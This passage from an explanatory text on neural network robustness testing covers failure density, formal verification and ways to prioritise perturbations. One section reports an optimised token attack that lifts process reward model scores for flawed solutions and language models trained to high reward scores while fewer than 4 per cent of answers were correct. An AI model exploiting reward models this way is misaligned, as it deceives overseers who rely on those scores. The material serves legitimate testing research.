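PROVERO gave a definite answer for more than 95 per cent of nearly 37,000 combinations of image and perturbation budget, tested across 38 image networks. On the MNIST networks, it used about 80,000 samples per image at the strictest setting, 687 times fewer than the standard method. By comparison, ERAN, a tool designed to prove that no failure exists at all, ran out of time on all five of the largest networks. On the smaller ones, it was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once the L∞ budget exceeded 0.05.

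The tolerance matters as much as the threshold. The strictest MNIST setting had a threshold of 0.01 per cent but a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, ten times as large. A "yes" at that setting rules out only densities above 0.11 per cent. At a density of 0.11 per cent, about 220 of the 199,920 possible one-pixel changes to a digit would be harmful.

### Changes to programs and reasoning steps

Testers perturb computer code by changing it in ways that preserve what the program does, because code can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel's brightness can. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, made 2.8 million such changes to Java methods (short named blocks of code). They renamed variables, swapped statements that did not depend on each other, inserted unused statements, and rewrote loops and conditions in equivalent forms. Three types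 of neural network then predicted each method's name from its body. In one case, renaming a variable from "other" to "var0" changed the prediction from "compareTo" to "getCount".

These changes mattered far more often than random noise usually does. Depending on the type of change and the type of network, between 29 and 65 per cent of them altered the prediction on average. However, most of the changed programs came from methods that the network had already named wrongly, and many of those predictions simply moved from one wrong name to another. The rates are lower for methods that the network had named correctly:

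| Type of network | Predictions that changed, for correctly named methods |
|---|---|
| code2vec | 10–43% |
| code2seq | 9–36% |
| GGNN | 2–9% |

The ranges cover the different types of change and data set. Even these lower rates would make pruning much less useful than it is for random pixel noise. At a density of 10 per cent, 900 random samples give a relative error of 10 per cent, and perfect pruning could reduce the number of tests only tenfold. The networks are much smaller than the language models that programmers use now, so current systems need their own measurements.

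The more recent *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found much less sensitivity to wording in process reward models, language models that score each step of a written solution to a mathematics problem. A language model rephrased, lengthened or shortened solutions without changing their logic. For the two reward models tested, each with about 7 billion parameters, the great majority of scores moved by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

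They also made changes that should have lowered the score. When they paired a solution with an unrelated question, the score from one model, Skywork, typically fell by about 0.8, while the score from the other, Qwen, mostly stayed high. An unchanged score is a failure in this test, and a pruning rule that discards every perturbation with no effect on the output would discard this failure too. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand how each perturbation should affect the output.

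### The objection that attackers do not sample

A low density is a poor guide to what happens when somebody searches for a failure, because an attacker has no reason to choose perturbations at random. Against networks without special defences, such searches nearly always succeed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Compass*, tested projected gradient descent, the step-by-step attack described earlier, with full access to the networks. It succeeded on 99.99 per cent of images for ResNet-50 and 99.16 per cent for VGG-16, two common image networks. A simpler, single-step attack succeeded on 79 and 76 per cent. These figures are percentages of images, and they are compatible with a tiny density for the reasons given in the previous section.

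Attackers can sometimes fool a network without access to it. Zhu and colleagues used projected gradient descent to build attacks on ResNet-50, and 53 per cent of them worked on VGG-16. Of the attacks they built on VGG-16, 41 per cent worked on ResNet-50.

The results for reward models show that resistance to random rewording is separate from resistance to an optimiser's search. Tiwari and colleagues used an optimiser to search for 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the score of flawed solutions. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. On the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the largest rise was from 0.29 to 0.35, and on Qwen the score fell.

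Even without an attacker, any process that optimises against a network's output, including ordinary training, can find failures that random sampling would miss. When the researchers trained language models to get high scores from the reward models, the scores rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4 per cent of the answers were correct.

Baluta and colleagues use a drawing of two classifiers to show that the density of failures and the worst case can rank classifiers differently. The numbers here are added to their example. Both classifiers label the same input correctly, and the tester considers all perturbations up to length 1. Classifier A has no failures within a distance of 0.5, but it mislabels 60 per cent of the perturbed inputs. Classifier B has a failure at a distance of 0.1, but its failures form a thin region that covers 1 per cent of the perturbed inputs.

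An attacker who can make changes of up to 0.3 can fool B but not A. Random noise spread evenly over the whole range fools A 60 times as often as B. B is also the better choice for randomised smoothing, a defence that runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common label. With two classes, smoothing would turn A's correct answer into a wrong one, because A gives most of the noisy copies the wrong label.

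The density measures how often perturbations from a given distribution cause a failure, while the minimum perturbation is the smallest change that can cause one. Webb and colleagues accept that the minimum perturbation may matter more when a capable adversary is looking for failures, and that their method may miss the ones such an adversary would use.

For random hazards, though, relying on the worst case can lead to the wrong choice. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans, where differences in equipment between hospitals add random noise. One network might withstand every allowed perturbation on 80 per cent of scans but be fooled by noise half the time on the rest, giving one patient in ten a wrong result. Another that withstands 95 per cent of random perturbations overall would make half as many mistakes, even if an attacker could fool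 it on many more scans.

Density and the size of the smallest perturbation that an attack needs are related, but neither can replace the other. Baluta and colleagues measured the largest perturbation budget at which the density stayed below about 0.1 per cent, and compared it with the smallest perturbation that an attack needed. For projected gradient descent, the correlation across 25 images per network averaged 0.86, but it was only 0.58 for Inception-v3, a large network. Because each correlation compares images within a single network, the results support using density to guess which images are easiest to attack, but are weaker evidence that it can rank networks.

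Training can also lower the density while doing little to stop an attacker. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models trained with 13 methods. Training on optimised attacks generally improved robustness to both attacks and random perturbations, but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images. Methods designed for random perturbations preserved more of that accuracy but gave less protection against attacks.

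Even when nobody is searching for failures, whether a density is low enough depends on how often the system runs. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces about 2.6 million frames a day. If each frame were an independent draw from the tested distribution, a density of one in a million would cause two or three wrong labels a day. Real frames are not independent, because the same dirt or fog persists across frames, so failures would tend to come in runs. This matters for a car that can ignore a single wrong label but not a full second of them.

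## Removing perturbations that provably cannot change the output

A proof can establish that no perturbation in a set changes the label, including perturbations that nobody has run. Random testing cannot, because even a million perturbations without a failure could miss a rare one. The set of inputs that the proof covers is called a certified region, and the tester can drop all of it from the test. Unlike the harmless directions described earlier, perturbations inside the region may still change the scores, but they cannot change the label.

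### Interval bounds

The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

margin = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.2

The original input is (0.6, 0.2), which gives h₁ = 0.4, h₂ = 0.3 and a margin of 0.7. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, x₁ can range from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. These inputs form a square (a box in higher dimensions) with infinitely many points.

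Interval bound propagation sends these ranges through the network in place of single numbers:

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and largest at 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone, so h₁ also lies between 0.2 and 0.6.
2. In the same way, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and so does h₂.
3. The margin cannot be lower than it would be with the smallest h₁ and the largest h₂, which is 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1.

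Since this lower bound is above zero, no perturbation in the box changes the label, and the tester can discard the whole box. The calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

The true minimum is 0.3, so the bound is lower than necessary. This matters at a budget of 0.15, where h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.7 and h₂ between 0 and 0.6, so the bound falls to 2 × 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.2. The true minimum is 0.1, so the label still cannot change, but interval bounds cannot prove it.

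The bound is loose because step 3 combines two values that never occur together. h₁ is smallest only at (0.45, 0.35), where h₂ is 0.3, and h₂ is largest only at (0.75, 0.35), where h₁ is 0.4. A negative bound therefore does not show that a failure exists. In a deep network, the looseness from each layer carries into the next, and the bounds can become too loose to prove anything.

For other levels of consequence, the tester has to bound a different quantity. The car that brakes only when the score for "van" exceeds 5.9 can crash even if the label doesn't change, so the tester needs a lower bound on that score to prune the car's tests.

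### Linear relaxation

Tighter methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. At a budget of 0.15, neither neuron's input ever falls below zero, so ReLU changes nothing and the margin simplifies:

2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) + 0.2 = x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.7.

This is smallest at (0.45, 0.35), where it equals 0.1, the true minimum.

At a budget of 0.16, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 ranges from −0.02 to 0.62. This range includes 0, where ReLU bends, so the margin is no longer one linear formula. A linear relaxation replaces the bent line with straight lines that enclose it. Because h₂ lowers the margin, proving a lower bound on the margin requires an upper bound on h₂. The straight line that rises from 0 at −0.02 to 0.62 at 0.62 provides one. Replacing h₂ with this line gives a lower bound of 0.05 on the margin, whose true minimum is 0.06.

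| Budget | Interval bound | Linear relaxation | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.16 | −0.26 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.172 | −0.33 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.15 | −0.10 |

In the last row the label really can change. At 0.172 it cannot, but even the relaxation fails to prove this.

### Splitting the region

When a bound is too loose, a verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) can divide the problem and try again on each part. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) describe the usual procedure, branch and bound, in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. For each part, the program looks for a perturbation that changes the label and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, it drops the part. If not, it splits the part in two and adds both halves to the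 list of parts left to check. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

The simplest way to split is by input value. For the box at a budget of 0.15, three splits are enough even with plain interval bounds:

| Part of the box | Share of the box | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ from 0.05 to 0.20 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| x₂ from 0.20 to 0.35, x₁ from 0.60 to 0.75 | 1/4 | 0.10 |
| x₂ from 0.20 to 0.35, x₁ from 0.525 to 0.60 | 1/8 | 0.10 |
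| x₂ from 0.20 to 0.35, x₁ from 0.45 to 0.525 | 1/8 | 0.025 |

This works poorly for images, because halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs once produces 2^3072 boxes. De Palma and colleagues therefore split on neurons. At a budget of 0.172, the only thing undetermined in the small network is whether h₂ is on (its input is positive) or off. If it is on, the margin is x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.7, which is at least 0.012. If it is off, the margin is 2h₁ + 0.2, which is at least 0.31. The margin is positive in both cases, so the whole box is safe.

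Splitting also helps when failures exist. At a budget of 0.2, they fill a triangle in one corner of the box that covers about 1 per cent of its area. If the tester cuts the box into 16 equal squares, interval bounds prove that 13 of them contain no failures. A random perturbation from the remaining three squares changes the label 1 time in 18, compared with 1 in 96 for the whole box, so the tester needs about a fifth as many runs to find a failure. Multiplying the failure rate in those three squares by 3/16 gives the failure rate for the whole box. The algorithm by Mangal, Nori and Orso in the previous section uses the same idea.

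On an image network, though, the undecided parts are defined by neuron states instead of simple ranges of pixel values, so drawing random perturbations from them is harder.

### Pixels that may vary freely

If the verifier cannot prove that every perturbation in a box leaves the label unchanged, it may still be able to prove this for the perturbations that affect only certain pixels. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) divides the pixels of an image into two sets. The "irrelevant" pixels can all vary at once within the budget without changing the label, as long as the other pixels stay fixed. Wu and colleagues call these other pixels the explanation because they regard them as the reason for the network's answer.

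The program starts with an empty irrelevant set and an empty explanation, then goes through the pixels one at a time. For each pixel, it uses a verifier to check whether the label can change if that pixel and all the irrelevant pixels found so far vary together. If the verifier proves that it cannot, the pixel joins the irrelevant set. Otherwise the pixel joins the explanation and stays fixed from then on. In an example with nine pixels, the proof succeeds for every pixel except 4, 5 and 8, so those three form the explanation.

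When a check fails because the verifier found a perturbed image with a different label, the tester also gets that image. If the verifier ran out of time instead, the pixel is still added to the explanation, which keeps the proof valid but can make the explanation larger than necessary.

On MNIST digits, with changes of up to 5 per cent of the brightness range, the explanation contained 181 of the 784 pixels on average and took 175 seconds to compute. Wu and colleagues first checked the pixels that had the least effect on the network's confidence. When they used a random order instead, the average rose to 294 pixels. A faster verifier that computes bounds but never splits reduced the time to 106 seconds but increased the explanation to 331 pixels.

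The word "irrelevant" can mislead a tester. In the small network with a budget of 0.2, no allowed value of x₁ changes the label when x₂ is fixed at 0.2, so x₁ is irrelevant. When both inputs vary, the verifier finds a failure at (0.4, 0.4), and x₂ becomes the explanation. But this failure needs both inputs to change. A tester who left x₁ at 0.6 and varied only x₂ would miss it, because the margin would never fall below 0.1.

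The proof therefore lets a tester drop only perturbations that leave every explanation pixel unchanged. An average MNIST digit has 603 irrelevant pixels, so the tester can drop 77 per cent of the possible choices of one pixel, 59 per cent of pairs and about 7 per cent of sets of ten. Noise that changes every pixel also changes the explanation pixels, so the method prunes none of these tests.

Pixels judged unimportant without a proof can still change the output. Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a popular tool that uses sampling to pick out the important segments of an image. They kept the segments that Anchors had chosen and replaced the rest with parts of other images. Over 1,000 replacements per image, the label never changed for only 37 of 100 MNIST images and 15 of 100 traffic-sign images. The comparison puts Anchors at a disadvantage, though, because the replacements could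 change pixels by far more than the 5 per cent that VeriX allowed for digits.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced a successor, VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time. De Palma and colleagues then changed the method in their program, FaVeX, which labels pixels "unknown" when the verifier runs out of time on them and lets them keep varying in later checks. This enlarges the region it searches for failures, so it finds more of them.

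They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with a network of about 25,000 neurons and a budget of 8/255 (eight of the 255 steps between black and white). Under the old definition, an explanation took two and a half hours per image and contained 461 pixels, and the program found no concrete failure for any of them. Under the new definition, it took 19 minutes and contained 462 pixels, 210 of them with a concrete failure. A tester mainly gains the failures and the shorter running time, because the number of pixels proved irrelevant hardly changes.

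### Treating neurons as branches

Software testers have long used a related technique, dynamic symbolic execution. The testing tool records which branch each "if" statement took during one run, then uses a solver to find an input that would make one of them take the other branch. A ReLU neuron resembles an "if" statement, since it either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once every neuron's on/off state is fixed, the network is linear, and a solver can find the lowest margin exactly.

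The difficulty is that the number of on/off patterns doubles with each neuron, so 300 neurons have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Mixed-integer programming represents each neuron's state as a variable that must be 0 or 1. *How to tell whether machine-learning systems are robust enough* (Matheson, 2019) describes an MIT method of this kind that ran about a thousand times faster than earlier ones. It found that slight perturbations could make one MNIST network misclassify about 4 per cent of the test digits. Once the method has proved a digit safe, no perturbation of that digit within the same budget needs testing.

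Many patterns are impossible, and finding one often rules out others. At a budget of 0.3, x₁ in the small network is at least 0.3. If h₁ is off, x₂ is at least as large as x₁, so their sum is at least 0.6 and h₂ must be on. The two neurons therefore cannot both be off. In a network with 300 neurons, this one contradiction would rule out a quarter of all patterns, whatever the other 298 neurons did. A small set of conditions that contradict each other is called an unsatisfiable core.

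Rangaya, Sng and Trinh (2024), in *Effective Search Space Pruning for Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use such cores to prune the search. They represent the network as a tree of neuron states, designed so that one contradiction can eliminate many branches. To find the core, they combine a binary search with a graph of the dependencies between variables. The binary search can shorten a long list of conditions quickly by testing large groups at a time to see which conditions the contradiction needs. Smaller cores are more useful because they exclude more patterns. A core of two conditions excludes a quarter of all patterns, while a core of ten excludes about one in a thousand. Rangaya, Sng and Trinh use the method to generate test cases and detect errors, and describe their experimental results as promising.

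This method prunes activation patterns rather than perturbations. Removing an impossible pattern saves solver time but eliminates no candidate perturbations, because the pattern contains no inputs. The method eliminates perturbations only when the solver proves that the label cannot change anywhere in a possible pattern.

Verifiers can learn from contradictions in a similar way. NeuralSAT, which Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) present in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, records the combination of states that led to each dead end and avoids that combination in the rest of the search. Its results in a public competition can be compared with those of other approaches.

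### What proofs cost in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen verifiers run on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, leaving 6 per cent of the problems undecided. NeuralSAT came fourth and left 22 per cent undecided. These figures compare whole programs, so they do not show how much learning from contradictions helps by itself.

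The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Time limit per problem | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
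| TinyImageNet image network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are small, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. The 7-billion-parameter reward models in the previous section are about fifty times the size of VGG-16.

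The three middle rows overstate the difficulty for ordinary images, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these benchmarks, had removed the images that a simple method could prove. One set of results without this filter covers six networks trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. It left 5 per cent of the 60,000 problems undecided, with a range of 1.3 to 14.3 per cent across networks. If each undecided problem used its full 1,000 seconds, they took 35 days of computing in total. At the 10,000 images a second assumed earlier, 1,000 seconds would be enough to test 10 million random perturbations of one image.

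A tester can skip any image that the verifier proves will keep its correct label under every perturbation within the budget. For one of these networks, with a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier proved this for 66 per cent of the images. For a network of the same design trained and tested at 8/255, it did so for 35 per cent. That network was also less accurate on unperturbed images, at 57 per cent compared with 84 per cent for the first.

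Methods that need little computation settle many problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a short attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It decided 46 per cent of the problems in the main track on a computer without a graphics processor. A tester can therefore start with an attack and quick bounds, and use branch and bound only on the problems that remain.

Proofs about individual pixels take longer because they need one check after another, up to 784 for an MNIST digit if the program checks each pixel separately. Under the old definition, FaVeX took more than seven hours per CIFAR-10 image on a network with 230,000 neurons. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that VeriX did well on medical data sets but failed on most image tasks when pixels could take any value, even with 200 neurons per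 layer.

A small increase in the perturbation budget can also prevent a verifier from finding a proof. Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, gave α,β-CROWN five minutes for each of 100 MNIST digits on each of ten networks. On average it proved 82 digits safe at an L∞ budget of 0.006, 54 at 0.007 and 22 at 0.008. Results varied widely between networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training, with a standard deviation of 29 digits at 0.007. The study is mainly about network pruning. Removing 40 per cent of the weights raised the averages by 3 to 5 digits, which is small compared with that variation, while removing 80 per cent lowered them by 20 to 38.

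### Wrong proofs and the wrong norm

A faulty verifier can discard real failures. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, although these counts include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the α,β-CROWN team had removed most images with known failures when it designed the benchmark, so these problems are unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

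Rounding can also cause errors, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. Two programs can compute slightly different scores for the same input, so when a lower bound is barely above zero, the tester should keep the region in the test.

A proof also applies only to the norm and budget it covers. For the small network, the label cannot change under an L∞ budget below 0.175 or an L2 budget below about 0.22, so at a budget of 0.2 only the L2 region of the two is safe. Under an L0 budget of one input, with no limit on the size of the change, raising x₂ from 0.2 to 0.44 changes the label.

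The gap is much larger for images. An L2 perturbation can put its entire length into one colour value, so an L∞ proof at 2/255 covers L2 perturbations only up to a length of about 0.008. The L2 budget of 0.25 in the earlier example is about 32 times as large.

Weather, camera movement and rewording do not fit any of these norms, so researchers first have to translate them into ranges of numbers. One benchmark in the competition handles camera movement by recording the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark represents each sentence as 30 numbers and uses the smallest box that contains its rewordings. The verifier proved 418 of these boxes safe and found failures in the other 662. A failing point in such a box may not correspond to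 any real sentence, so the tester still has to find a rewording that produces the same error.

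## Choosing perturbations by their predicted effect

A tester can also prune perturbations by predicting their effects, which takes far less computation than proof and can handle fog, rotation and other changes that don't fit a norm. A perturbation with a low predicted effect may still cause a failure, so the prediction is a reason to test it later rather than to consider it safe. The choice of prediction method depends mainly on the tester's access to the network. Methods that use gradients require the network's weights, while others need only the probabilities or labels it returns.

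### Estimating the margin from its gradient

The gradient of the margin gives the rate at which the margin changes as each input increases. Multiplying each rate by the planned change in that input and adding up the results gives a first-order estimate:

estimated margin = original margin + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d,

where the g's are the rates and the δ's are the changes. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the input (0.6, 0.2) has a margin of 0.7 and a gradient of (1, −3). Raising x₁ by 0.1 should therefore increase the margin to 0.8, and raising x₂ by 0.1 should reduce it to 0.4. Both estimates are exact, because neither neuron switches on or off.

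Larger changes can switch neurons on or off, which can make the estimate badly wrong. At the input (0.4, 0), the margin is 1.0 and h₂ is off, so the gradient is (2, −2). According to the estimate, raising both inputs by the same amount has no effect. But raising both by 0.6 turns h₂ on and lowers the margin to −0.1. A tester who ranked perturbations by gradient would rank this failure low.

The tester computes one gradient for each competing class. Scoring a candidate then takes one multiplication per changed input for each class. Nine gradients are enough to rank all 199,920 one-pixel changes to a digit. But the estimate always ranks either black or white as the most damaging value for a pixel, so it cannot identify a pixel where only a middle grey causes a failure.

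If a test allows every perturbation within a norm bound, the tester does not need a list of candidates. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the top-ranked perturbation follows directly from the gradient. It is the worst perturbation for a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient. Projected gradient descent repeats this step, recomputing the gradient each time.

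Wang and colleagues also measured how well the estimate ranks perturbations. For each test image, they drew 28 perturbations and ranked them by the estimate and by the true margin. They compared the two rankings using a score that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0.52 for random order. For tiny amounts of noise, the score was 0.95 on photographs of house numbers and 0.93 on CIFAR-10. For natural changes, such as rotation, zoom and blur, it was only 0.57 on both datasets, little better than chance. These changes were 80 to 100 times as large as the noise in L2 norm.

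The researchers therefore propose using the estimate for perturbations below a size threshold and running the network on the rest. Testing the network on natural changes is often worthwhile anyway, because many of them matter. In one experiment, a network for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) had a clean accuracy of 68 per cent, which fell to 3 per cent when the researchers applied the most damaging available natural change to each image.

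Gradient ranking saves little time when applying the perturbation takes longer than running the network, because the tester usually has to create the perturbed image before computing the estimate. Across the five tasks that Arif and colleagues timed, applying the perturbations took between 0.09 and 77 times as long as running the network. At the highest ratio, skipping every network run would save little more than 1 per cent of the total time. Some networks also have misleading gradients, so a tester has to audit the low-ranked candidates.

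### Using explanations to decide where to perturb

A saliency map scores each part of an input by its influence on the network's output. It ranks places to perturb, whereas the gradient estimate ranks complete perturbations. Most saliency methods start from gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image, and Integrated Gradients averages them along a path from a blank image to the real one. LIME needs only the network's outputs, but it has to run the network on many altered copies of each input.

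Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, used a saliency map to test a small wheeled robot. Its network turns each camera image into a speed and a turning rate, which should keep the robot on a track marked with coloured tape. The researchers looked for patches of noise that would drive it off the track:

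1. They grouped 16,048 camera images by appearance and by the robot's movement, and took one image from each of the 51 groups.
2. They computed an Integrated Gradients map for each of these images and added the maps together, ignoring signs.
3. They converted the total into probabilities, so that the search would usually place noise where the map was high but could still place it elsewhere.
4. In each of 1,000 rounds, the search added, removed, moved or resized a circular patch of noise. A perturbation could have up to ten patches covering less than a tenth of the image.

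The search had two objectives: to change the steering as much as possible, on average over the 51 images, and to alter as few pixels as possible. These conflict, so the search kept an archive of up to 20 perturbations that no other perturbation beat on both counts. The researchers then ran every archived perturbation in a driving simulator. They repeated the search 30 times and compared it with three simpler versions:

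| Search | Median share of perturbations that drove the robot off the track | Median time per search |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement, no archive during the search | 53.85% | 3,752 seconds |
| Archive, one image at a time | 50.0% | 2,920 seconds |
| Archive, 51 images | 57.5% | 4,556 seconds |
| Archive, 51 images and saliency map | 70.0% | 5,915 seconds |

The last two rows show the effect of the map most clearly, because their searches differ only in how they place the noise. The map raised the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, but the search took 30 per cent longer. If each archive held 20 perturbations, the search with the map found about 8.5 failures per hour and the one without it about 9. The main saving therefore comes afterwards, in the simulator, where 6 of the 20 runs produce no failure instead of 8 or 9.

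The researchers also combined speed of failure and number of altered pixels into one quality score for the successful perturbations. The full method scored 0.73 and random placement scored 0.65, a statistically significant difference. The 51-image search without the map scored 0.68, which was not significantly lower than the full method's score.

Even a simulator is an imperfect predictor. Sohail and colleagues tried 60 of the perturbations on the physical robot, and 43 of them drove it off the track. They had run each perturbation twice in the simulator, which predicted failure in only 58 of the 86 runs for those 43. A tester who discarded every perturbation that looked safe in simulation would have missed about a third of the real failures. The physical track had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may explain some of the difference. Only 3 of the 61 predicted failures were false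 alarms.

Saliency maps can guide changes to meaning as well as to pixels. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) represents each handwritten digit as a set of curves with movable control points. It usually picks a point near an area with high saliency and, in one version, moves it towards the centre of that area. It found up to 125 per cent more failing digits than DeepJanus, which picks both the point and the direction at random, and was up to seven times as fast. It also found up to 208 per cent more failures when replacing or adding words in film reviews, and up to 27 per cent more when reshaping roads in a driving simulator.

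These are the largest gains across several configurations, and some of the failures may not be real. Human assessors judged that only about 70 per cent of the failing inputs still had their original label. If a perturbed 3 now looks like an 8, the network is right to change its answer.

### Letting earlier results choose the next test

A surrogate is a small model, fitted to the results so far, that predicts the outcomes of tests not yet run. In *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, Duan, Che and Yang (2026) combined a surrogate with a saliency map in a tool called BayesWarp.

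BayesWarp first uses the map to choose the region to perturb. It keeps the most salient tenth of the pixels, draws boxes around the connected patches, merges boxes that overlap or lie close together, and limits the total area to 60 per cent of the image. Unlike the robot search, it confines its main changes to this region.

It then covers the region with a coarse grid and chooses how much to lighten or darken each cell, blending smoothly between cells. The grid has 16 cells for an ImageNet photograph, four for a CIFAR-10 photograph and one for a digit, so the surrogate handles at most 16 numbers instead of 150,528. If the search stops making progress, the tool adds a little random noise.

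The search tries to move the image from its original class to a chosen target class. It scores each perturbed image as

λ × p(target) − (1 − λ) × p(original),

where the p's are the probabilities that the network assigns to the two classes, and λ is p(target) divided by the sum of the two. At first p(target) is small, so the score mainly rewards lowering the original class's probability. As the target becomes more likely, the emphasis shifts to raising it further. After a fixed number of runs, the tool moves on to the next most likely class, which helps it find different kinds of error.

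The surrogate, a Gaussian process, predicts this score for any grid setting and gives a standard deviation for the prediction's uncertainty. In each round, BayesWarp draws 32 candidate steps, adds the standard deviation to each predicted score, runs the network only on the candidate with the highest total and discards the rest. For example, a candidate with a predicted score of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25 beats one with 0.30 and 0.05, because its actual score could exceed the prediction by more.

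Duan and colleagues tested six image networks with 10,000 perturbations for each starting image. The SmoothGrad version of BayesWarp found 15 to 29 per cent more failures than the best competing method on the four larger networks, and around twice as many on the two digit networks. The competing methods look for perturbations that activate particular neurons or patterns of neurons. However, BayesWarp counts any change of label as a failure, even one between two similar classes. It also continues after finding the first failure for an image, so many of its failures may be near-duplicates.

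The researchers also tested the tool with one part removed at a time. Without the saliency map, it found between 47 and 60 per cent as many failures as the full tool. With the map but random choices instead of the surrogate, it found 5 per cent as many. This second result would make the surrogate by far the more important part, but the published count is exactly 5 per cent of the full tool's count on all six networks, to the last decimal place given. Six separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so another team needs to confirm the size of this effect.

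BayesWarp needs access to the network's weights only to compute the saliency map. The surrogate uses only the class probabilities. The version without the map, which finds about half as many failures, is therefore a reasonable guide to what a tester could achieve with queries alone.

*BET* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2022), an older tool designed for testers without access to the weights, does not use a surrogate. It relies on convolutional filters containing patches of neighbouring weights with the same sign. Suppose three neighbouring weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising the three corresponding pixels by ε changes the filter's output by 0.6ε, while changing each by ε with a random sign typically changes the output by only 0.37ε.

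BET has no access to the weights, so it tries changing all the pixels in a block or strip by the same amount and keeps the change if the target class becomes more likely. With the same number of queries, it found more failures than one other tool that can only query the network and four tools with full access to it. BET still has to run the network on every candidate change, so its advantage comes from proposing better candidates.

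### Predicting combinations from singles and pairs

A car's camera may face fog, glare and vibration at the same time, and two perturbations that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. TestifAI, Arif and colleagues' tool from the earlier example of 216 combinations, tests every perturbation alone and in pairs, then predicts the accuracy for larger combinations.

The simplest prediction assumes that perturbations act independently. If accuracy is 0.9 under scaling, 0.8 under blur and 0.7 under a change of contrast, the predicted accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for scaling with blur, and 0.504 for all three. Measuring accuracy under pairs of perturbations tests this assumption. With 1,000 images and a true accuracy of 0.72, the measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.014, so 0.71 would fit the prediction, but 0.65 would be about five standard deviations too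 low. A chi-squared test squares these deviations and adds them up over all the pairs to check whether the total is larger than chance would explain.

The rule needs a correction when clean accuracy is well below 1, because multiplying the raw accuracies counts the same clean errors more than once. For a network with a clean accuracy of 0.82, the rule would predict a joint accuracy of 0.67 for two harmless perturbations, although the true joint accuracy is 0.82. Dividing each accuracy by the clean accuracy before multiplying them, and then multiplying the result by the clean accuracy, corrects the prediction.

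TestifAI makes its predictions without assuming independence. It trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees, on the individual results from the singles and pairs. The forest predicts how likely the network is to label an image correctly, given the severity of each perturbation. A tester can then use it to estimate the average accuracy over a range of conditions, such as "blur above 2 and brightness at 5".

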